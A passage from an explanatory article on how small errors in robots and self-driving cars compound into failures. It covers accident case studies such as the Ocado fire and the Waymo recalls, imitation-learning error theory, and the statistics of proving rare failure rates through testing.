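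*Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service, 2019) reconstructs the next hour from the company's security cameras. The warehouse's air-sampling system, meant to catch fires early, did not detect this one as designed. An engineer saw the flames at 2:15, when the fire had been burning for 34 minutes. Staff tried to put it out themselves and did not call the fire service. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. When they realised it was still burning, they turned the sprinklers back on and called for help, about an hour after the fire had started.

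The layout that suited the robots also made the fire hard to fight. A conventional warehouse has aisles for forklift trucks between the racks. Ocado's storage blocks had no aisles, and people were not meant to enter them, so firefighters could not reach the burning goods. More than 300 firefighters worked at the height of the fire, which lasted four days and destroyed the building. About 100 residents had to leave their homes because of fears that a three-tonne cylinder of toxic ammonia might explode. Four firefighters needed treatment for minor smoke inhalation. Ocado put the cost at £100 million and planned to cut 400 jobs, according to the BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*.

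A faster response might have saved the warehouse, but nobody has established this. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Presentation* (2019) concluded that the building was certain to be a total loss given the factors that had already let the fire grow. Those factors include the late call and the five minutes without sprinklers, so the conclusion does not rule out that a call at 2:15 would have saved the building. The service was also reviewing its own performance, and the conclusion clears its crews of blame, but it is plausible because the crews tried every available method and could not reach the fire.

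Ocado later added smoke detectors and heat sensors and removed the plastic lids from its robots. Removing the lids may be the most dependable of these changes because it eliminates a part that could burn, whereas detectors can fail again.

### One flaw in thousands of robotaxis

The Andover fire spread physically from the robot to its surroundings. When robots share software, an update can put the same flaw into all of them within days, without any physical spread between them.

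Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In September 2025 it gave most of its fleet new software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a car would correctly slow or stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, the hinged sign that tells traffic to wait. The software would then wrongly calculate that the car was in the bus's way and make it drive on. The older feature caused this error only in combination with the new prediction method, much as the lunar lander's altitude filter had been reasonable until ispace changed the landing site.

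The flaw affected 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with it. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume*, so it covered roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks between the wide release and the completed repair, or 1.5 million miles per citation. At the fleet's average of about 650 miles a week, one car would have taken more than 40 years to get a citation. Some violations go uncited, so violations happened more often than this, but a test with a few cars could still easily have missed the problem. In a fleet driving this much, a collision like the one caused by the Cruise flaw, expected once every 10 million to 100 million miles, would happen between once every five weeks and once a year.

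Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more violations in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, and asked the company to suspend service around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused because it considered the repair sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district documented 19 violations in all, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing the street; schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

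In a later case, on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading students. The car's software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. No crash followed. These preliminary findings come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), published before the agency had determined a probable cause.

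Five human drivers also illegally passed the same bus. But the car had stopped correctly, and it drove on because a person assisting it remotely gave it false information. Repairing the prediction software could not have prevented that. Remote help adds a human judgment that can override the car's correct decisions as well as its wrong ones.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents in its earlier investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said the repair was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Both statements could be true if the later incidents fell mostly between November and March. NHTSA keeps the total number confidential, so outsiders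 can't calculate how the rate changed. It also has not yet established whether the repair failed or other causes, such as wrong answers from remote assistants, produced the later violations.

The next recall concerned flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going. The flood swept the car away without injuring anyone, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Detecting a hazard does not prevent an accident unless the software also chooses the right movement, which in this case was a full stop.

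The flood recall covered all 3,791 of Waymo's driverless cars. On the day of the incident, the company restricted when and where they could drive if a fast road was likely to flood. Shared software and central control let a company change thousands of cars in a day, an advantage that owners of ordinary cars don't have. But the restriction only kept the cars away from likely floods. It didn't make them stop when they reached one, and Waymo was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the recall in May.

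In July 2026, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) described cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, possibly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In November, after cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, covering its entire fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had barred Waymo's cars from its freeways a few days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

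This sequence of recalls shows that after a company fixes how its cars handle one rare situation, others remain to be found, and it may have to return to a similar problem within months. A recall of the whole fleet does not mean that every car has misbehaved, and it does not measure how often the cars crash or injure people.

### Comparing the six cases

| Case | First error | What enlarged it | What limited it | Cost |
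|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenuity, Mars, 2021 | A lost image gave later images wrong timestamps | False corrections tilted the helicopter and created new errors | A wide stability margin; no camera input near the ground | No damage; it landed about 5 metres off target |
| Amazon drones, Oregon, 2024 | Software reported a false height | No other sensor could overrule it; both drones had the same update | The drones were over a test range | Two crashed drones |
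| Hakuto-R lander, Moon, 2023 | A filter rejected correct altitude readings | The software kept comparing new readings with its own wrong estimate | Nothing during the descent | The lander and two small rovers |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Software recorded a frontal collision as a side collision | A map error and an immediate restart; poor disclosure afterwards | A wheel-rotation check stopped the car | Worse injuries to a pedestrian; a recall of 950 units; suspended permits |
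| Ocado, Andover, 2019 | A charging fault ignited a robot's lid | Failed detection, a late emergency call, sprinklers off for five minutes, dense storage | Residents left the area; nothing saved the building | A warehouse; about £100 million |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025–2026 | Software calculated that stopped cars were blocking buses | One update reached 3,067 cars; a remote assistant gave a wrong answer in a later case | A software repair, though violations continued | No reported collisions; a recall and federal investigations |

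In several of these cases the machine had correct information and did not use it. The lander's rangefinder measured its true height, and the Cruise car's camera showed the woman's legs. Better sensors alone would not have helped in either case.

Luck also helped limit the damage. Ingenuity's software ignored the camera when the helicopter was near the ground, for reasons unrelated to timestamps, and Cruise's wheel check was meant to catch faults in the car. Neither was designed to stop the error it did, so it would be unwise to rely on similar luck in future.

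Accident reports are good evidence that a chain of events can happen. They are poor evidence of how often it does, because investigators choose cases for their outcomes. To find the chance that an error leads to harm, one would need

probability of harm after an error = errors that led to harm ÷ all errors,

and accident reports contribute only to the top of the fraction. NHTSA's Cruise file gives an idea of how much is missing. Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five ended in a collision and three of those in injury. So fewer than one recorded conflict in 200 led to contact. This isn't the missing probability, since a conflict can arise without any error by the car, but hardly anyone outside the company and the regulator would have heard of the other 1,108.

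Errors without consequences often go unreported. The wrong map label in San Francisco may also have been present when other Cruise cars drove down the same street without incident. It contributed to an injury only when a car stopped in that lane with someone underneath. Looking for such errors only in accidents makes each one seem more dangerous than it usually is, because the times it did no harm are left out.

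The people who supply the evidence often have a stake in the findings. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, which removed confidential passages before publication. Koopman recommends assuming that both investigations present Cruise as favourably as possible. Waymo wrote its own recall reports. Findings are firmer when physical traces or outside witnesses support them. Austin's school buses, for example, carried cameras that recorded passing cars independently of Waymo.

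Hindsight makes causes look more obvious than they were. Few engineers would have listed a collision like the Nissan's, which threw the woman into the next lane, as a likely accident, and Cruise employees called the idea of preparing for it an "insane hypothetical". A fairer test is whether the designers could have identified the danger from what they knew at the time. ispace probably could have, because it had real lunar terrain to simulate and knew where the lander was going. Cruise had little reason to foresee this particular collision, but it only had to consider that a person might be under the car after a crash, however they got there.

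## How small errors grow during a task

Accident reports can't show how often a small error grows into a failure. Theorists instead assume a certain chance or size of error at each moment and calculate how the errors add up over a whole task.

### Chains of steps

Suppose a robot clears a table in 20 steps, such as picking up a cup, carrying it to the dishwasher and setting it in the rack. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 succeed is

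0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

To finish the whole job 99% of the time, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.95% on every step.

Retrying failed steps helps a great deal. Suppose the robot notices 90% of its failed steps and retries each of them once, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 99.3%,

and the robot finishes the whole job about 86% of the time. Most of the remaining failures are ones it never noticed. If it noticed every failure, a single retry would bring the figure to 95%. Unlimited retries with the original 90% detection would bring it only to 90%, so in this example better detection is worth more than extra attempts.

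The steps in a real task are not independent. A retry often meets the same obstacle as the first attempt, such as glare that hides a cup. If retries succeed only half the time, the robot finishes the job 57% of the time instead of 86%. A step can also succeed in a way that spoils a later one. For example, a robot that picks up a cup by the rim may be unable to turn it over and set it in the rack. Agia therefore plans long tasks by estimating and maximising the probability that the whole sequence succeeds.

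Shared causes can also make the simple calculation too pessimistic. Suppose each step succeeds every time in half of all kitchens and 90% of the time in the other half. The average is still 95%, but the robot now finishes the job every time in the easy kitchens and 12% of the time in the hard ones, or 56% of the time overall. The average success rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how often a robot will complete the job.

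### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Each step in such a chain consists of many small movements. A controller that chooses ten movements a second makes 200 choices in 20 seconds, and each choice affects what the robot senses next. This matters in imitation learning because the training data mostly show situations a skilled demonstrator got into. If the arm drifts to the left of the demonstrated path, its camera images no longer resemble the training images. The next movement is then more likely to be wrong and can take the arm further from the path.

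Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on the damage this can do. In the notation of a follow-up paper, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the limit is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Here π is the learned controller, π* is the expert it copies, and T is the number of movements in the task. J is the expected total cost of a task, where each movement has a cost between 0 and 1. If a bad movement has a cost of 1 and a good one has a cost of 0, J is the expected number of bad movements. ε is the average probability that the learned controller chooses a different movement from the expert, measured in situations that the expert gets into.

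In a task of 200 movements with ε = 0.001, the expected number of bad movements would be Tε = 0.2 if errors did not carry over, or an average of one in every five attempts. When errors do carry over, the bound allows an expected number of up to T²ε = 40 bad movements per attempt.

The reason for the square is fairly simple. Until its first mistake, the robot is in a situation that the expert could also have been in, so ε applies. After the mistake, in the worst case, every remaining movement is bad. If the chance of a mistake is 0.001 at every movement, the expected cost is at most

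0.001 × (200 + 199 + … + 1) ≈ 20.

The bound is twice as high because ε is only an average. All of the risk might lie in the first movement, so that one attempt in five goes wrong immediately and stays wrong for all 200 movements. That gives an average of 0.2 × 200 = 40 mistakes per attempt, exactly the bound, so nobody can lower it without further assumptions. Less extreme cases can also produce many mistakes. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem by Kääriäinen whose formula gives about 18 mistakes for the same T and ε.

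Doubling the task to 400 movements quadruples the bound to 160 bad movements. At 1,000 movements the bound is 1,000, so it allows for every movement to be bad.

### Collecting corrections where the controller goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers first train a controller on an expert's demonstrations and then let it run. For each situation the controller reaches, the expert supplies the movement they would have made. The engineers add these answers to the training data, train a new controller on all of it, and repeat. In the early rounds, the expert can take control part of the time, because a poor controller would otherwise spend much of the run in situations that a better one would never reach.

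With training of this kind the limit becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

which grows in proportion to the length of the task if u stays the same. This ε is the error rate in situations that the learned controller itself reaches. The new symbol, u, is the most that one wrong movement can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

Whether DAgger helps depends mainly on u. If the arm strays slightly and the expert could bring it back after five bad movements, u is 5 and the bound for the earlier example is 5 × 200 × 0.001 = 1 bad movement. If the arm knocks a glass off the table, even the expert can't recover, so u may be as large as 200, which makes the bound 40 again.

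The controller must also be capable of matching the expert in all the situations collected, or ε will be large. The theory requires a number of training rounds that grows roughly with the length of the task, and an expert must be available to supply the answers. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. Crashes in a game do no damage, but a half-trained controller on a real robot arm can break the arm or whatever is near it.

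### Movements that are never exactly right

The T²ε bound treats each movement as either matching the expert's or not. That suits a game with a few buttons, but a robot arm can move by any distance, and a learned movement almost never matches the expert's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that ε can equal 1 even when the average difference between the learned and expert movements is tiny. The bound is then useless, so the analysis has to track how the size of an error changes over time.

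They proved that errors can grow exponentially even under conditions that look safe. In their setting, the robot and its surroundings respond to commands without randomness. The system is stable, meaning that if two copies start slightly apart and receive the same commands, the effect of the initial gap dies away exponentially. It remains stable with the expert in control, and the expert responds to similar situations with similar movements. The learner has only recordings of the expert, cannot practise, and does not know exactly how the system responds to commands.

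Within these conditions, Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks in which a controller can copy the demonstrations with only a small error, e, but its error in use is at least proportional to

1.05ᵀ × e,

up to a cap that depends on how smooth the controller is. Over 200 movements, 1.05ᵀ is about 17,000. The result holds for any training method that produces a "simple" controller, meaning one that responds smoothly, uses only the current situation, and adds the same random noise everywhere if it adds any.

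Errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system. Stability guarantees only that the gap between two copies of the system shrinks when both receive the same commands, and a learned controller changes its commands in response to the gap. The proof uses two systems, A and B, that look identical in the demonstrations but need different corrections.

In A, a second motion of the robot keeps sideways deviations from growing. The demonstrated movements cancel that effect, so a sideways deviation grows by, for example, 20% per movement. The expert would correct such a deviation directly, but never strays sideways in the recordings, so the learner has no example of the correction. In B, under the same demonstrated movements, a sideways deviation switches sides and shrinks by 5% with each movement.

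Suppose the learned controller corrects a sideways deviation by a times its size. Each movement then multiplies the deviation by

1.2 + a in system A, and −0.95 + a in system B.

A deviation shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. This requires a to be below −0.2 in system A and above −0.05 in system B, so no value works for both. The best compromise, −0.125, makes the deviation grow by 7.5% per movement in either system. At that rate, a 0.01-millimetre error grows to about 14 millimetres after 100 movements.

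More complicated controllers can avoid this problem. A controller with memory can compare its last command with what happened next, identify which system it is in, and choose the right correction. In a simplified version of the problem, a controller can also alternate between the two possible corrections, since one of them removes the deviation. Choosing between them at random also usually works, although a wrong choice makes the deviation larger.

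These tricks don't help in general if the system is unstable without the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if such a system has enough dimensions, errors can double with every movement for any controller that has learned only from ordinary demonstrations. After twenty movements, an error can be about a million times larger. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the usual path can solve the problem even here, because they show how the expert corrects deviations, and a simple controller can learn to do the same.

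The researchers also simulated one of their stable systems. During training, a simple controller became better at predicting the expert's movements in held-out demonstrations but worse at controlling the system. Engineers who choose between controllers by prediction error alone could therefore pick the worse one. Random commands eventually did better than every learned controller, because the system was stable by itself and the random commands did not react to deviations.

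### Committing to several movements at once

Action chunking means that a robot carries out several movements from one set of sensor readings. This delays its response to surprises such as a slipping cup. But *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that reacting less often can prevent errors from growing exponentially.

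An invented example shows how. Suppose a controller's imperfect reaction doubles the deviation each time it takes in new readings, while the system itself shrinks the deviation by 10% per movement. With new readings at every movement, the deviation is multiplied by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 each time. With new readings after every eight movements, the multiplier for the whole chunk is

2 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.86,

and the deviation shrinks. Seven movements would be just enough in this case. Under their assumptions, Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks the error over the whole task stays within a constant multiple of the copying error, however long the task is. The robot has to carry out the chunk for this to hold. Predicting eight movements and using only one is not enough.

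The system must also be stable by itself. Many robot arms meet this condition because a fast low-level controller moves the hand to each commanded position and corrects small disturbances on the way. Chunking made performance much worse on a simulated running robot that lacked this stability.

Chunking works in tests of robot arms, but only partly because it reduces error growth. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunking with controllers that chose each movement separately but used a reading from several movements earlier. The table gives success rates from two families of simulated tasks, Libero and Robomimic.

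| Tasks | One movement at a time, newest reading | Chunks | One movement at a time, older reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

Researchers had often said chunking works because it reduces the number of decisions in a task. But the delayed controllers, which choose each movement from an older reading, made as many decisions as ordinary ones and still did about as well as chunking on Libero. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older reading helps because it dates from when the robot had accumulated less error. They prove that both methods have the same limit on error growth in smooth systems. Over 20 movements, with chunks or delays of ten, the growth factor falls from about a million to 121.

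They also found that pauses in the human demonstrations can cause mistakes, even without error growth. When people open a drawer by remote control, they often pause after reaching the handle, perhaps to check the grip. Nothing changes during the pause, so a controller that uses only the newest reading can't tell how long it has waited and may pull too early. Predicting actions in chunks helps because one chunk can include the whole pause.

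Delay alone did not match chunking on Tool Hang, a task that requires a precise insertion. When the researchers varied the delay at random, success rose to 71.8%, close to the 75.2% achieved with chunking. They conclude that a chunking controller benefits from learning many relationships between past readings and present movements, much as an average of several forecasts tends to be more accurate than a single one. The jump from 28.0% to 75.2% therefore does not measure how much damage compounding error does.

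### Adding noise to demonstrations

For systems that are unstable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small disturbances to the demonstrations. As the expert controls the robot, software adds a small random push to each command, so the robot keeps straying slightly and the expert keeps bringing it back. The recording pairs each situation with the movement the expert intended, without the push. Engineers then train the controller on a mixture of these recordings and undisturbed ones.

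Zhang and colleagues prove that error then grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. Random pushes are enough because they move the robot furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the data contain the most corrections in those directions. In a simulation, however, training on the disturbed commands instead of the intended ones ruined performance. Using only disturbed demonstrations can also teach the controller a slightly wrong path.

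This method performed about as well as DAgger or better on simulated running and humanoid robots. It avoids DAgger's main practical difficulty because engineers collect all the data before any learned controller runs. But the proof assumes the system responds smoothly, and the researchers warn that equal noise in every direction may not suit highly dexterous work. A random push that is harmless while an arm crosses open space could jam a key in a lock.

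### Why contact leaves less room for error

A delivery robot with ten centimetres to spare on each side of a doorway can be several centimetres off course and still get through. If a gripper has only one millimetre to spare on each side of an object, it can be half a millimetre off and still close around the object, but if it is one and a half millimetres off, one finger comes down on top of the object.

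Contact also turns position errors into forces. If an arm moves a millimetre too far through the air, it is simply a millimetre out of place. If it presses against something hard, the force is roughly

force = stiffness × distance.

If a robot and the object it presses on have a combined stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, moving one millimetre too far produces a force of 20 newtons, about the weight of two kilograms. Moving five millimetres too far produces 100 newtons, which could crack a glass or push it over. The robot's fingers may also hide the point of contact from the camera when an accurate reading matters most.

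The theory is also weakest for contact, because the favourable results for chunking, delay and added noise assume that a small change in position or command has a limited effect on what follows. At the edge of a hole, a tiny difference determines whether a peg slides in or jams. Contact can sometimes reduce small errors, since a bevelled edge guides a peg into its hole and closing fingers can centre a cup between them. Designers of factory tools use such shapes deliberately, but a general-purpose robot has to handle objects whatever their shape.

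Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured error growth directly in simulation. Goyal, an independent researcher, added a small error to one movement and compared the robot's path with an undisturbed run over the next 24 movements. On four Robomimic tasks, the median growth rate was lowest for moving a can, at 0.009 per movement, and highest for Tool Hang, at 0.026. Because

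growth = exp(rate × number of movements),

these rates correspond to a deviation 1.2 times as large after 24 movements for the can and 1.9 times as large for Tool Hang.

The ordering fits the idea that precise contact makes errors grow faster. Goyal cautions that this does not prove difficulty is the cause, and four tasks is a small sample. Simulators only approximate friction and impact, so the figures for real objects could be higher or lower.

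### Comparing the theory with measurements

The exponential results come from specially constructed systems, and errors grow more slowly in typical robot tasks. On Libero-90, controllers that chose one movement at a time still succeeded in 69% of attempts. That would be very unlikely if small errors usually doubled with each movement.

Goyal also found that deviations typically grew quickly over the first few movements and then levelled off. When Goyal fitted the growth rate over eight movements of a lifting task, the deviation was growing fast enough to double within that window in about 70% of the situations tested. When the rate was fitted over 24 movements, the share was 21%. Extending the early growth rate over a whole task would therefore greatly exaggerate the final error.

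Deviations levelled off even when the robot replayed fixed movements without any new readings, so the slowdown did not depend on feedback. Choosing a new movement at every moment often stopped a deviation from clearly growing but rarely made it shrink. Deviations clearly shrank in at most 88 situations per task and did not clearly shrink in hundreds of others. Many of these controllers had learned only from expert demonstrations, without special training in how to recover. Feedback helps correct a deviation only if the controller has learned a suitable response.

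A task can succeed without the deviation shrinking, as long as the deviation levels off within the task's tolerance. In the tests by Lazzati and colleagues, chunking controllers moved the can successfully 97% of the time, although Goyal seldom found clear shrinkage on any task. A deviation of three millimetres may be harmless for a hand closing around a can but too large for an insertion. This could help explain why a robot can be dependable at one job and unreliable at another that looks similar.

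Goyal's test may still understate the problem, because it introduced one error at a time and did not measure whether new errors add to old ones. A real controller makes new errors throughout a task, and more of them when the scene differs from its training data. The test also leaves out larger-scale recovery, such as noticing a dropped cup and picking it up again, which raised the success rate from 36% to 86% in the 20-step example.

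The evidence supports the remedies that theorists propose better than it supports their worst-case estimates of how fast errors grow. DAgger, noisy demonstrations and widely spread data all give the controller examples of how to return from a mistake, and practice on a real robot can do the same. Based on the measurements, Goyal similarly recommended that engineers train recovery explicitly, because controllers seldom learn it by copying good performances.

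## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

Training a robot to recover from its mistakes should make it fail less often, but only trials can show how often it still fails. A few dozen trials are enough to show that a robot fails about one time in three, but showing that a robot fails less than one time in a thousand takes thousands of trials.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a robot has the same unknown chance p of failing at every attempt, and no attempt affects the next. The chance that it completes n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for p, statisticians usually look for the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

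(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If a robot makes 300 attempts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability is about 1%. To bring that limit below 1 in 1,000, the robot needs 2,995 attempts without a failure, which take about 100 hours at two minutes each.

The same calculation works for time. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate, t hours without one give an upper limit of 3 ÷ t failures per hour. Showing that the rate is below one per million hours takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for one robot working day and night. At one failure per million hours, 100,000 household robots each working ten hours a day would still have one dangerous failure a day on average.

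The 95% means that a robot with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would pass the test only 5% of the time. The chance that a robot that passes is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test. A robot that fails on average once in 10,000 attempts is ten times better than required, but it still has a 26% chance of failing the test, because it may fail at least once in 2,995 attempts.

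If the robot fails once, the limit comes from the chance of seeing no more than one failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 4.74 ÷ n.

One failure in 2,995 attempts raises the limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000. A test that allows one failure needs 4,742 attempts, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. Engineers have to choose between these tests before they start. If they plan 2,995 attempts and extend the test to 4,742 only after a failure, a robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts gets a second chance, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

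### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before robots had learned controllers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years.

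Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could keep finding and fixing faults until a trend line predicted the required reliability. In data from one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that remain late in testing rarely cause failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a clean run is likely to continue. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, they derived

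chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t),

where t₀ is the number of clean hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. To be 99.9% sure that a robot will get through its next eight-hour shift, this observer would need 7,992 clean hours, or 11 months of continuous running.

American road traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs data from about 96 deaths.

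Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week in late 2025, and a fleet driving at that rate would cover 275 million miles in about two years and eight months. Kalra and Paddock's argument still holds for proving safety before release, because a company can drive that far only by putting many cars on public roads. Testing for more frequent events, such as injuries, takes much less driving. If the benchmark is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

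### Why evidence about learned controllers goes out of date

All these figures assume that the trials resemble the robot's real work. Suppose a robot never fails in bright rooms but fails 10% of the time in dim ones, and 2% of its real work is in dim rooms. Its overall failure rate is 0.2%, twice the limit of 1 in 1,000. If engineers test it only in a bright laboratory, it will pass all 2,995 trials. But if they draw the trials at random from its real work, about 60 will be in dim rooms, and the robot will almost certainly fail at least one.

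This matters for any machine, but it is harder to plan for with a learned controller because engineers often don't know which differences affect the controller. Repeating trials in the same few places doesn't solve the problem. If a robot completes 300 attempts without failing in each of ten kitchens, it has 3,000 successes but has been tested in only ten kitchens. By the exact form of the zero-failure bound, up to 26% of all kitchens could still have some feature that makes the robot fail.

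Workplaces also change after the test. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much a self-driving car's winter record should count in summer if the car and its software stay the same. In their example, assessors were 90% confident that summer driving was no more dangerous than winter driving, but under cautious assumptions 1,000 clean winter scenarios were worth only about 120 summer ones.

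Retraining a robot's neural network adjusts many of the values that produce all its movements, so extra practice with glass cups could make the robot worse at handling plates. Engineers who correct a hand-written rule, by contrast, can often work out which other parts of the program use it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the version of the software that the claim is about. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that replacing a sensor or introducing a new tool or task can also invalidate a claim without any obvious failure, although minor changes may need only targeted tests.

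On a strict reading, engineers would reset the count of failure-free trials to zero after every update. That wastes information if the update is small, but carrying over the whole count is riskier. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and that engineers can rule out such harm only by running the repaired software for a long time. A company that retrains its controller every month may never complete a 3-million-hour test on any version.

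### Starting from earlier evidence

Taking into account what engineers knew beforehand can reduce the testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies Bayesian statistics, which update an initial probability as results arrive, to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of human drivers' rate. The cautious version of the calculation treats the remaining 10% as the chance that the car is slightly worse than a human driver.

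If engineers start out 90% confident that the car is safe enough, the odds are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The failure-free miles have to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. If the engineers start out only 10% confident, the odds have to improve 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

Most of the reduction in test miles therefore comes from the initial 90% confidence, which needs strong evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety system that uses no machine learning and that engineers can check thoroughly. That is reasonable for a separate system that stops the car, but it is hard to see what would justify such confidence in a learned controller alone. The reduction also disappears if one person dies during the test. Their formula then requires about 1.6 billion miles instead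 of 69 million, while the classical formula requires about 435 million.

The same method can calculate how much testing a system needs after retraining. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a failure. If engineers are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles. If they are 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. The requirement grows because the calculation's only basis for confidence in the new version is its relation to the old one. If engineers seriously doubt that relation, they would do better to find direct evidence about the new version.

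### Simulating rare events

A simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot at once, each faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing one program that received an input every minute would take 42 years, even at 1,000 times normal speed. Ten thousand computers working in parallel at that speed could now finish the testing in a day and a half. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, compared with just over 20 million driven on real roads.

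Engineers can save more time by making dangerous situations artificially common, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a child steps in front of a robot carrying hot drinks on one trip in 10,000. The engineers make this happen on every second simulated trip and count each resulting spill as 1/5,000 of a spill. If children actually step out on one trip in 1,000, the estimated risk of these spills is ten times too low. The simulator also has to reproduce how the child moves, how the robot reacts and how the drink spills.

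Importance sampling can't account for a danger that is missing from the simulator, such as the terrain near Atlas Crater that ispace had not simulated adequately. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) write in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that the real mix of environments is hard to model, which can bias the resulting guarantee.

Their own method, SureSim, corrects a simulator with real trials. Engineers run many simulated trials and repeat a random selection of them on the real robot. The corrected estimate is

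simulated success rate + average of (real result − simulated result) in the repeated trials.

If the simulated success rate is 88% and the real robot does 8 percentage points worse than the simulator in the repeated trials, the estimate is 80%. In tests of robot arms, SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%, but it gave no benefit when the simulator was too inaccurate. It is better suited to estimating ordinary success rates than the rates of rare failures. If a real failure happens once in 10,000 attempts, 50 repeated trials will almost certainly miss it, so they can't show whether the simulator represents it correctly.

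### Learning from a working fleet

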